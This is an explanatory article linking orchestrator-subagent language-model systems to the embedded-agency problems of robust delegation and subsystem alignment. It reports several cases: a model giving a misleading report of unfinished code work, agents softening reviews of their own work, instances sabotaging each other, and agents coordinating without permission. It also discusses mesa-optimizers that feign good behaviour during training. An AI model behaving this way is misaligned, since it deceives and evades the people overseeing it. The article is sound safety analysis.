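# Orchestrator and subagent language-model systems as a test of robust delegation and subsystem alignment

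## How orchestrator and subagent systems work

An orchestrator and subagent system is a group of language-model programs in which one member, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, starts other members, called subagents, to do them, and builds its answer from what they send back. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began using such a system for web research in a commercial product in 2025. By September 2026, the largest runs of cooperating agents had reached about 10,000 members. The agents can read only the text that the software gives them, so they must share information in writing, whereas a manager and staff can also rely on overheard conversations and memories of past meetings.

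### Instances, weights and context

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. How it continues depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company can run many copies of the same weights at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently because each has its own context, made up of the instructions, messages, tool results and earlier output that it can read at that moment.

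A language model's context has a limited size. In *Subagents*, a chapter of his guide to working with coding agents, the programmer Simon Willison puts the usual limit at about 1,000,000 tokens and adds that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. These limits have changed little in two years, though the models have improved a great deal. A subagent gets around the limit by starting with a fresh context. It does the long reading there and returns only the result to the orchestrator.

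An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It requests a web search or a change to a file, reads the result, and makes the next request. The model only writes text. Ordinary software around the models, called a scaffold, carries out the requests, passes messages between instances, and determines when an instance starts and stops. The orchestrator starts a subagent with a tool request, and the subagent's report arrives in the orchestrator's context much like search results.

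Willison gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His website had a page that displayed the changes between versions of a chapter, and he asked Claude Code to mark the individual changed characters in a darker red or green. Claude Code first started a subagent and asked it to find the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styling behind the page. It named three directories to search and suggested some keywords. After a few seconds the subagent returned a summary with file names and line numbers, which gave the orchestrator what it needed to start editing. The orchestrator's instruction did not mention the change Willison wanted, but this caused no trouble because the subagent could find the code without knowing why it was needed.

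### One task through Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), an engineering post about Claude's Research feature, describes a larger system. Its figures are for 2025 models, which newer ones have long since overtaken, but the system's structure is still the usual one. In the version Anthropic tested against a single agent, the orchestrator (called the "lead agent" in the post) ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, so they differed in weights as well as in context.

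One of the test questions required listing all the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. For a question like this, the scaffold starts the orchestrator, which writes a plan and saves it to a store outside its context. The scaffold cuts off any context that grows past 200,000 tokens, so a plan kept only in the context could be lost partway through the work. The orchestrator then writes an instruction for each subagent and starts them, typically three to five at a time.

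Each subagent searches in its own context. It reads the results, looks for gaps, adjusts the next query, and repeats this until it has enough information. Then it sends a summary of its findings to the orchestrator. For the board-member question, the summary would list the board members of the companies assigned to that subagent. The orchestrator combines the reports and checks whether they answer the question. If they don't, it starts more subagents or revises its plan. Once they do, a separate citation agent goes through the draft and the documents to attach a source to each claim, and the user receives the result. The system with subagents answered the board-member question, which a single Opus 4 agent had failed to answer by running one search after another.

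The orchestrator waited while the subagents worked. It could not redirect a subagent that was going in the wrong direction, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could delay the whole system. Anthropic accepted these limitations because waiting kept the coordination simple. The orchestrator's first instruction to each subagent therefore had to be right, because it could not correct the instruction until the subagent reported back.

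### The four-part instruction

Early versions got this wrong in several ways. Orchestrators started 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents kept searching the web for sources that did not exist or distracted one another with constant updates. The most instructive failure occurred because Anthropic at first let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one run, a subagent with this kind of instruction investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three had followed a reasonable reading of their instructions, but none could see which reading the others had taken.

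Anthropic's remedy was to have the orchestrator give every subagent four things:

- an objective;
- an output format;
- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for the task.

For the chip shortage, such an instruction might ask for a dated list of the causes of the 2021 crisis in car chips, with a source for each. It might suggest company filings and the trade press as sources, and set a boundary by excluding anything after 2022 because another subagent is covering that period. (This example is illustrative; Anthropic's post does not spell one out.) The subagent will never see the other subagent's work, and it can learn of that work from the boundary but not from the objective alone.

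Anthropic also told the orchestrator how many agents and tool calls to use for different kinds of task. Finding a simple fact called for one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison for two to four subagents with ten to fifteen calls each, and complex research for more than ten subagents with clearly divided duties. These rules are advice to a model, so they work only as far as the orchestrator follows them. Anthropic noted that small changes to the orchestrator could unpredictably alter the subagents' behavior. Lecture slides from UT Austin now teach the same four parts, describing a delegation prompt as "a four-field contract" and listing a budget among the boundaries.

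### What the 2025 system gained and what it cost

Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic published this relative improvement but not the underlying scores. The gain was largest on questions that split into many independent searches, such as the board-member question.

The system also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, a little under 4 times the single agent's use. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide for developers, gives a range of 3 to 10 times a single agent's use for equivalent tasks.

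Anthropic did not report a comparison at equal token use, so the 90.2% gain may partly reflect the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of whether agents can find obscure information online, the company found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. The gain is therefore good evidence that several contexts can take in more information than one, but rather weak evidence that the agents cooperate well. In the same post, Anthropic warned that these systems were badly suited to tasks with many dependencies between the parts, including most programming. Claude Code now routinely uses subagents anyway, though the job in Willison's example was easy to separate from the rest of the work.

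### A subagent as instruction, context, tools and model

A formal description that covers Claude Code, Anthropic's research system and most others comes from Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, a paper on a system whose orchestrator designs each subagent as the need arises. They define an agent as a tuple of four elements:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, which states the current objective and what counts as success. C is the context, which here means only the background material that the orchestrator selects for the subagent. T is the set of tools, which determines what actions the subagent can take. M is the model. I and C make up the subagent's working memory, and T and M make up its capabilities.

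The orchestrator in this scheme has just two actions. Delegate(Φ) starts a subagent with the chosen four elements, and Finish(y) ends the run with the answer y. Suppose the orchestrator is at step t, in a state sₜ that contains the history so far, and that its action aₜ is to delegate. The scaffold starts an instance of the model Mₜ, restricts it to the tools Tₜ, and lets it read Iₜ and Cₜ and nothing else from the orchestrator. The subagent works and returns an observation oₜ, which typically holds a concise summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if something went wrong. The orchestrator's state then moves on:

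sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where δ is the rule that adds the new information to the old. The subagent's own steps do not appear in the formula. They reach the orchestrator only as far as oₜ contains them.

All four parts of Anthropic's instruction (objective, output format, guidance on tools and boundaries) belong to I in this tuple. Guidance on tools belongs to I rather than T because it is advice, whereas T is a restriction that the scaffold enforces. A subagent can ignore advice against editing files, but it cannot edit them if it has no tool for doing so.

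Ruan and colleagues also describe the orchestrator as a tuple, in which its only tools are Delegate and Finish. It therefore can't search, open web pages or run programs itself, and after the first step it learns about the outside world only from what subagents return. In other designs, such as Claude Code, the orchestrator can also act directly and gather information itself.

The quantity that the whole system should maximize is the chance of success minus a charge for cost:

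E[ 1{Success(G)} − λ · Cost(τ) ]

Here E is the expected value, 1{Success(G)} equals one if the system achieves the user's goal G and zero otherwise, τ is the full record of the run, and λ is the weight on cost. The subagent's tuple does not include G. A subagent works toward the success criteria in I, which the orchestrator wrote, and has access to the user's goal only if the orchestrator put it into I or C.

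### What each handoff loses

The subagent receives only the parts of the orchestrator's state that the orchestrator copies into the instruction or the background material. What gets left out can include the user's exact wording, a condition the user mentioned once, approaches the orchestrator already rejected, and the reason the subtask matters. Ruan and colleagues name two opposite errors, noisy over-sharing and harmful omission. Copying the whole state would prevent omission but cause over-sharing, and it would give up the short, clean context that was one reason for having a subagent. The orchestrator therefore has to choose what to copy before anyone knows what the subagent will run into.

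The loss of information on the way up, from subagent to main agent, is easier to measure. Anthropic's later guide describes a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. A subagent reads the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long, and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs, such as the order's status and date. This removes at least 95% of the text, which is usually what the designer wants. But if the history also showed that the same part had been replaced twice before, the main agent would not have that fact, and nothing in the summary would indicate that it was missing.

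Subagents' reports also tend to leave out doubts and dead ends. A subagent may have tried six searches that found nothing and settled for a poor source on the seventh, yet its list of findings may not show any of this. In 2025, Anthropic's human testers caught a problem of this sort that automated evaluations had missed. The early agents consistently preferred web pages written to rank high in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers.

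The orchestrator writes its instruction before it has the subagent's findings, and the subagent writes its report without access to the orchestrator's full purpose. Each must therefore choose what to include with incomplete information about what the other needs.

The losses add up with more handoffs. Anthropic's guide compares this to the "telephone game", in which a whispered sentence gets garbled as it is passed along. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The guide recommends dividing work by what an agent needs to have read rather than by type of job, so that the agent that writes a feature also tests it. For large outputs, the 2025 post recommends that the subagent save its work to a file and send up only a reference, so that the orchestrator can open the original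 instead of relying on a paraphrase. This preserves the output but does less to preserve the reasoning behind it, unless the subagent writes that down too.

### The scale in 2026

Coordinating agents are now an ordinary product feature. In Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, users work with a general coordinating agent that can start other agents and bring in specialists. The largest known runs are on a much larger scale.

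OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September the company's agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow by proving that a fluid that starts smoothly can reach unbounded speed in finite time under a smooth outside force. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours from the first launch. Across all the work on this problem, agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. If the messages were of moderate length, most of what any one agent wrote never reached another. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison's note, also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), gives a consistent estimate.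 It calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

OpenAI divided the agents in the run into groups whose members could message one another, rather than putting them all under one orchestrator. It gave the groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. OpenAI's researchers did part of the orchestrating themselves. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other work and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. They also replaced the model during the run when a further trained version became available,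 using written results to connect the old agents' work to the new agents' work.

Anthropic's best-known run, also from September 2026, was smaller. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that around 950 agents searched a massive DNA database. They found an enzyme system of unknown function next to an array of repeated DNA, a pattern that resembles the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The announcement drew controversy, which Hunt (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. With so little supervision, the results depend heavily on what the agents write to each other.

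### Two problems from the theory of embedded agency

Before any of these systems existed, theorists had described two problems that sound much like the ones they face. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their world, smaller than it, and made of parts, including robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation is the problem of building a helper or successor that reliably pursues the delegator's goals, even when it is more capable than the delegator. Subsystem alignment is the problem of building one agent from parts that do not optimize for unintended goals or work against each other.

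An orchestrator delegates to subagents whose work it mostly does not see, though to the user the whole system looks like one agent made of parts. The two subagents that both researched 2025 supply chains failed to coordinate because their instruction was vague, not because they had goals that conflicted with the orchestrator's. This example leaves open whether orchestrators face problems of robust delegation and subsystem alignment, or just the older, simpler problem of dividing work among helpers who cannot read each other's notes.

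## The case that orchestrators face robust delegation and subsystem alignment

Demski and Garrabrant first defined both problems in 2018, in a series of posts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The definitions concern what one agent can decide, know and check about another, and don't refer to any particular technology. If an orchestrator and its subagents fit the definitions, they face the problems, even though the definitions are older than the systems.

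### Robust delegation

An agent much smaller than the world may be unable to reach its goals as it is. It can make tools, build a successor, or learn and grow over time, but these help only if the result is more capable than the original agent. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a special kind of principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interest. Each agent has all the power in a sense, the initial agent because it decides exactly what the successor will be like and the successor because it is much more intelligent.

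The problem has several versions. A person may want to build an AI system that helps with the person's goals, an agent may want to be sure it can trust its future selves, or an AI system may have to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy. MIRI's 2018 post *Robust Delegation* also compares the problem to royal succession and to organizations that must stay true to their purpose over the years.

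Part of the difficulty is that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, so it cannot write them out in full for a successor. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel may realize only after seeing the options that a short walk to the station matters more. The delegator also wants to avoid doing all the work, so the successor must have some freedom to act, to learn things the delegator does not know, and to handle situations the delegator never considered. This can go wrong without any ill will. Demski and Garrabrant write that a successor might be malicious, but also that "we don't even know what it means not to be" malicious.

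"Embedded Agency" extends the problem to agents that never build a successor. Someone playing a video game is outside it and can assume that the game will not rewrite their mind. An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, so its future self is another part of the world, which its present actions may or may not push in the right direction. Keeping its own goals stable is therefore essentially the same task as building a successor that shares them. In both cases, the agent must trust a mind whose exact actions it cannot predict, a requirement known as Vingean reflection.

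Demski and Garrabrant come closest to describing a modern orchestrator when they discuss a 2018 proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei. In that proposal, many simulated copies of a small agent form a large tree and solve a hard problem by splitting it into parts. Demski and Garrabrant object that the small agent would need to know how to avoid starting harmful computations further down the tree, as well as how to split problems. For example, it would have to avoid using all its copies for a brute-force search that finds something with a high score and little real value.

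### Subsystem alignment

That objection leads to the second problem, subsystem alignment, in which the adversary may be inside the agent. An agent can't solve a hard problem in a single act of thinking, so it has to break the problem into smaller computations, some of which may work against the whole. Demski and Garrabrant trace this conflict to subgoals, pointers and search.

In their example of a subgoal, a house-building agent starts a subagent to deal with the stairs. If the subagent cares only about stairs, it has no reason to leave room for the bedrooms. In another example, an agent that wants to save the world starts a subagent that wants only to make money, and the subagent proposes plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world for extra profit. A subgoal should therefore refer to the main goal, so that the subagent cares about stairs only as part of a house.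 But the subgoal cannot contain the whole main goal, because then the house builder would contain a second house builder.

Each part of an agent has to work from pointers, which are indirect references to the main goal. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that does not pass along everything it wants can request "do X" without getting "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". Once the agent judges its parts by an estimate of their success, the parts can do well by improving the estimate instead of the work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

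When nobody knows how to split a problem any further, people can search for a solution by trial and error. For example, a programmer who cannot write a good translation program can write a program that searches for one. If the problem is rich enough and the search strong enough, the search may find something that is itself an optimizer, meaning an algorithm that does substantial computing to find things that score well on some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the outer search the base optimizer and its product a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta"). A base optimizer whose objective is to get pizza might produce a mesa-optimizer whose objective is to knead dough and chop ingredients. The search keeps this mesa-optimizer because kneading and chopping led to pizza in every case that the search checked.

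Trained neural networks are the usual candidates for mesa-optimizers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that a mesa-optimizer can arise whenever training adjusts a flexible model step by step, including when the model is trained to predict the next word. The mesa-optimizer's objective only has to match the training objective on the training data, just as an image classifier can learn to call anything white a dog if that works on its training images.

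A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might behave well during training only to survive it. Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified case to show why testing cannot rule this out. Suppose that a program should only ever print 1, that printing 0 would be catastrophic, and that the tester cannot understand the code. For each program p of length L, let W_p be the time before it first prints 0, with W_p = ∞ if it never does. Let BB(L) be the largest finite W_p among programs of that length. This is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. To be certain about a random program of length L, the tester would have to watch it print BB(L) ones. Even if every other program of that length were easy to test, the average time would be BB(L)/exp(L), because there are exponentially many programs, and this still outgrows every computable function. The argument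 shows that passing tests alone can't establish trust in an arbitrary program, but it doesn't give a testing time for real models, which are not random programs.

A design may also depend on how capable its parts are. It is robust to scaling up if it keeps working when the system gets better at optimizing, and robust to scaling down if a weaker version at least fails safely. It is robust to relative scale if it does not need its parts to be similarly powerful. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the acting part becomes much stronger, it may find it easier to fool the other part than to succeed. They conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them without a strong explanation of why it always can.

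### Where an orchestrator fits

No paper or post seems to have applied the two 2018 terms to language-model orchestrators element by element, so the table below is an interpretation of the texts. A match is exact if the orchestrator system has the feature Demski and Garrabrant describe, partial if it lacks an important piece of that feature, and loose if the resemblance is only general.

| Element of the theory | Part of an orchestrator system | Match |
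|---|---|---|
| The initial agent decides what its successor is like | The orchestrator sets the subagent's instruction, context, tools and model | Partial |
| The successor is more capable than the delegator | The subagent's model, usually the same or a cheaper one | Loose |
| The delegator cannot write out its goal in full | The instruction | Exact |
| The successor acts and learns on its own | The subagent's loop of tool requests and results | Exact |
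| The future self is part of the world | The saved plan that an orchestrator reads after losing its context | Exact |
| Subgoals should point back to the main goal | The objective and boundaries in the instruction | Exact |
| A part may convince the system instead of doing X | The subagent's report | Partial |
| Search may produce a mesa-optimizer | Training of the model | Loose |
| Trial and error replaces explicit design | Automatic revision of subagents' prompts | Partial |
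| The design should not depend on relative scale | The gap in ability between orchestrator and subagent | Partial |

The exact matches arise because a subagent receives its task as text. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, finds the same arrangement in Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, points out that this text has no fixed format that software could check, so whether the subagent gets the right task depends on how well the orchestrator writes.

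An orchestrator is in one respect worse off than Demski and Garrabrant's initial agent, because it passes on someone else's goal, which it knows only from that person's words. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy new shoes. The user has unstated conditions about size, budget and timing, and an agent that takes the request literally may not meet them. An orchestrator that delegates the purchase to a subagent has to guess which of these conditions to spell out.

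The dilemma of the second house builder also reappears in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of safety in multi-agent systems. In its set-up, a principal agent receives a task x and may send a subordinate an instruction d, which is all the subordinate can read. In full delegation, d is the same as x, which keeps the goal intact but makes the subordinate a second house builder. In partial delegation, the principal breaks up the task, rephrases it or leaves out context, so the subordinate works on the stairs without knowing the full plan for the house.

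Narrow instructions can lead even copies of one model, with identical weights, to work against each other. Anthropic asked three instances of the same model to port the same program, each to a different programming language, without initially telling them about the others. Instances of every model tested began to sabotage each other's work, although nearly all the runs with Mythos 5, one of the newer models, ended in a truce. The experiment does not measure how often delegation causes such conflicts, because the experimenters wrote the conflicting instructions themselves and there was no orchestrator.

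Of the theory's claims, the one about future selves best fits Anthropic's research system. An orchestrator that loses its context continues from its saved plan without whatever the plan left out, just as a poorly instructed subagent works without whatever its instructions left out. In both cases, one instance writes the text and another reads it.

Orchestrators fit the robust delegation problem less closely in how the successor is made. Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator fills in all four parts of a subagent, and *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, grades them partly on whether they consult model cards (developers' summaries of what a model can do) before choosing a subagent. But choosing a model from a list is much less than deciding its goals, which the developer set in training before the orchestrator began. The successor is also rarely more intelligent than the orchestrator.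 Anthropic's 2025 system, for example, used the stronger model as the orchestrator. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem came closer when a model with further training took over, working from written results, but people had trained the new model and arranged the change.

### From an instruction to a misleading report

The best documented example of the pointer problem in software comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher who had worked extensively with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a Python program to asynchronous code, which can work on one job while another waits. The new version also had to allow interruptions at various points. The model first wrote a plan that listed the changes, called for tests and made the purpose of the conversion fairly clear.

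The model then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but left the program running on the old ones. It did not implement the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Each part of that description was true, but a reader would have concluded that the conversion was done. The model did not mention the gaps when the researcher asked how the new code worked, but when asked directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it had not. When the researcher explicitly told it to remove the old versions, it again left the job incomplete without saying so.

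The delegator here was a person, who tried the program and found it did not work. An orchestrator in the same position would have received a tidy summary and passing tests. If its only tools were Delegate and Finish, as in Ruan and colleagues' design, it could not have opened the code itself. It could have sent a second subagent to check the code, but that subagent would also have depended on an instruction. Redwood Research reports that when agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes worded the instructions in ways that made the reviews less critical.

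The post attributes this behavior to "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to appear to have done well, which probably arose because training rewarded work that looked good on tasks that are hard to check. This is very close to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X", but the match is partial because the pressure came from earlier training, not from the current delegator. The researcher also attributed the behavior to a set of habits rather than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage, acknowledged that some of the failures might reflect a lack of skill, and was working on unusually hard tasks.

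Newer models do much better. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's published test results for those models, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If the lower rate held in ordinary work, an orchestrator with 50 subagents would still receive two or three dishonest summaries, and it would not be obvious from the summaries which ones were dishonest.

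### Optimizers found by search

The search Demski and Garrabrant had in mind normally takes place in training, before an orchestrator starts a subagent. The developer's training process is the base optimizer, and the orchestrator only uses the resulting model. Training can still give a subagent dispositions that nobody asked for. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission. OpenAI believes that training them to work as subagents under an orchestrator played an important role in making them defer to other agents. They had apparently learned to follow an orchestrator in a way that carried over to other agents. This fits the theory's claim that a search can select for something that is useful in training but has other effects elsewhere, and it does not require a mesa-optimizer with an objective of its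 own.

Developers also search over the prompts that subagents receive. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (2026) describes this for MAGIC, a consumer assistant made up of an orchestrator and specialized subagents. For each subagent a, an optimizer called GEPA looks for the prompt that does best on a short list of yes-or-no checks:

p*ₐ = arg max over pₐ of E[ rₐ(x, pₐ) ]

Here pₐ is the prompt, x is an example from a set held back for testing, rₐ is the score on the checks, and E is the average over those examples. For the subagent that picks items, the checks cover whether an item has the attributes the customer wanted, whether substitutions are acceptable, and whether the choice rests on what the tools returned. The customer's overall satisfaction is not in the formula and enters only through the design of the checks. To tie the subgoal to that satisfaction, the developers based the checks on recurring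 failures and linked them to four broader areas of quality. They also explored a second method that optimizes the whole system together.

In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the delegating agent does the searching itself. It reads the records of earlier batches of subagents and revises their prompt and tools before assigning the next tasks. Its instructions forbid changes that fix only one task's failure, a sensible guard against solutions that work only on examples already seen. The agent is improving its parts by trial and error, as the theory describes. The match is partial because the search selects among ways of directing a model that could already pursue goals, rather than creating a new optimizer.

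### Unequal orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator's ability to detect bad reports depends partly on how capable it is. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. A system that saves money by putting a weak orchestrator over strong subagents would therefore be less able to detect bad reports. However, because the scouts followed a script, the gap could be wider or narrower with subagents that tailor their reports to the listener.

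Delegation also works badly when the models are too weak. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of orchestration in business software, gave delegation scores of 0.86 for Palmyra X6 and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two strongest models tested. Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70, GLM 5.1 scored 0.58, and the fast, cheap models scored between 0.42 and 0.45. The study concludes that below a certain level of capability, giving a model the option to use subagents produces failures instead of useful work. Such a design is not robust to scaling down, in the sense that it does not remain useful with weaker models, but the scores do not measure whether the failures were safe.

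### The link in print

The nearest published argument is *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), which applies microeconomics to a supervisor agent and its subagents. It calls the gap between what the supervisor intended and what the system does "agency loss". Demski and Garrabrant also describe robust delegation as a special type of principal-agent problem. The 2026 paper treats unequal information as harmless on its own, because fully aligned agents report truthfully, and attributes the danger to subagents with covert goals. Demski and Garrabrant's account also covers cases like Anthropic's chip-shortage searches, in which no subagent had a covert goal.

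*Solving coordination won't solve alignment* disputes a claim on social media that an advanced AI would have to solve open alignment problems to keep its own subagents aligned with it. It argues that most of the gains from coordination are available among copies and peers, without anyone creating a new mind or overseeing a more capable one. It grants that copies can diverge because their contexts differ, and that an AI that built a successor smarter than itself would face the same problem as its human developers. Anderson instead stresses that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has, such as willingness to accept correction.

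Writing for MIRI in 2018, Demski and Garrabrant allowed that subsystem alignment might not be very difficult for subgoals that an AI explicitly starts, provided the designer knows how to avoid misalignment by design and how to delegate goals robustly. An orchestrator explicitly starts subagents to pursue subgoals, but it works with models whose dispositions came from training. It also knows its goal only partly, and its instructions cannot convey all of that goal. On this reading, most of the subsystem alignment problem becomes a robust delegation problem, and the case depends on whether better instructions and ordinary checking are enough to solve it.

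## The case that these are ordinary coordination failures

Two of Anthropic's subagents both researched 2025 supply chains because an instruction was vague, and a longer instruction fixed the problem. On the opposing view, nearly all failures between orchestrators and subagents are of this kind. An agent leaves out a fact, does not ask for it, or does not read the reply. Offices have the same problems, and managers deal with them without a theory of agency. People who hold this view can accept that robust delegation and subsystem alignment may become serious problems for some future system, but they claim that present-day subagents lack the features that make those problems hard.

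### Why subagents might be the easy case

Much of the difficulty in robust delegation comes from the successor's greater intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant write that the initial agent has to judge the reliability of something more powerful than itself, and the successor has to act well in situations the initial agent cannot understand. A subagent that runs on the orchestrator's own model, or on a cheaper one, raises neither difficulty. The orchestrator could usually have done the work itself if it had more room in its context, so it can understand what the subagent sends back.

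A subagent's goal is also short-lived. It is text that the orchestrator wrote a few minutes earlier, and both the goal and the instance disappear once the subagent submits its report. A mesa-optimizer that behaves well only to survive training needs a later opportunity to pursue its own objective, and an instance that ends after one report has none. But this argument applies only to the instance, because the next subagent starts from the same weights, with any bad tendencies that training left in them.

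Short runs limit how hard a subagent can optimize. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. In the mildest, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height suggests. In the second, someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the third, harder optimization reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the worst, an intelligent agent manipulates the measure on purpose. These forms tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger, so a subagent that makes ten or fifteen searches should mostly produce errors of the mildest kind, such as choosing a source that looked better than it was. But training involves far more optimization than any single run, and Redwood Research's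 case of the unfinished code conversion suggests that habits from training can surface in short tasks.

The orchestrator also writes each subgoal in words, a case that Demski and Garrabrant conceded "might not be that difficult". Someone reading the log of the chip-shortage run can identify the missing sentence, which nobody can do for an objective stored in a network's weights.

The two theorists also wrote that they were "not trying at all to draw direct lines" from most of their research problems to specific failures of AI systems. They hoped to replace confused basic concepts of agency, and they compared their work to science rather than engineering. An engineer whose subagent searched the wrong directory can reasonably address the problem without rethinking those concepts.

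### Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related argument in a LessWrong comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). He thought the first part of the post seemed to assume subagents with long-term goals, which could compete with one another. He suggested that an agent might instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies.

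Shah gave the example of writing a post, during which Shah aims to write a good post and does not think about how it serves any larger goal. Yet Shah does not recheck every word or compress every sentence until it carries as much information as possible. Perhaps doing so would be a new strategy, which Shah would judge against broader goals before adopting, or perhaps the subgoal includes a time limit. Either way, Shah thought it wrong to describe the writer as optimizing a long-term preference for the best possible post.

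Orchestrators can apply two of Shah's three limits directly. The scaffold can stop a subagent after a set time or number of steps, and it can withhold tools. A subagent that designs stairs but has no tool for moving walls cannot do much harm to the bedrooms. The third limit, to normal strategies, is less secure because it depends on what the model learned to treat as normal.

Neither author replied to Shah in the thread, but Garrabrant answered another reader, who had asked how the part of an agent that forms beliefs could be too strong. Garrabrant said that such a part might slightly distort its picture of the world to gain more control, then use that control to make the world easier to predict. But Garrabrant called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to have a part its programmers put in gain too much power while faithfully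 pursuing its assigned goal. This is a considerable concession to Shah, because an orchestrator's subagents are parts that somebody deliberately put in.

"Embedded Agency" discusses a related proposal, which is to search for good stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a powerful search may still find optimizers with their own objectives, and that these would have an incentive to act as agents. Their reply is about powerful searches with no built-in limits, so it does not show that Shah's limits on time and actions would fail.

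In another comment, a machine-learning practitioner who writes as nostalgebraist pointed out that Goodhart problems come up in all sorts of engineering, and that engineers often contain them without any philosophical advance. One of nostalgebraist's own models could only choose which items to show a user, so even a superhuman AI in its place could not do much damage. This argument works well for the subagent that searched Willison's code and returned file names, but it is weaker for a subagent that can edit files and run commands.

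### What went wrong in seven agent systems

If the ordinary view is right, records of failed runs should contain mostly mundane errors. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined such records from seven systems. These included ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play roles in a software company, and Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator. Later studies usually start from the resulting classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

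The researchers read 150 traces (full records of runs) and developed the failure categories from them, without starting from a list of expected failures. Six experts took part in the annotation. To test the definitions, annotators labeled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A language model then labeled a much larger set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. The final dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces.

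MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. Each share below is the mode's proportion of all recorded failures, taken from the published version.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
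| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
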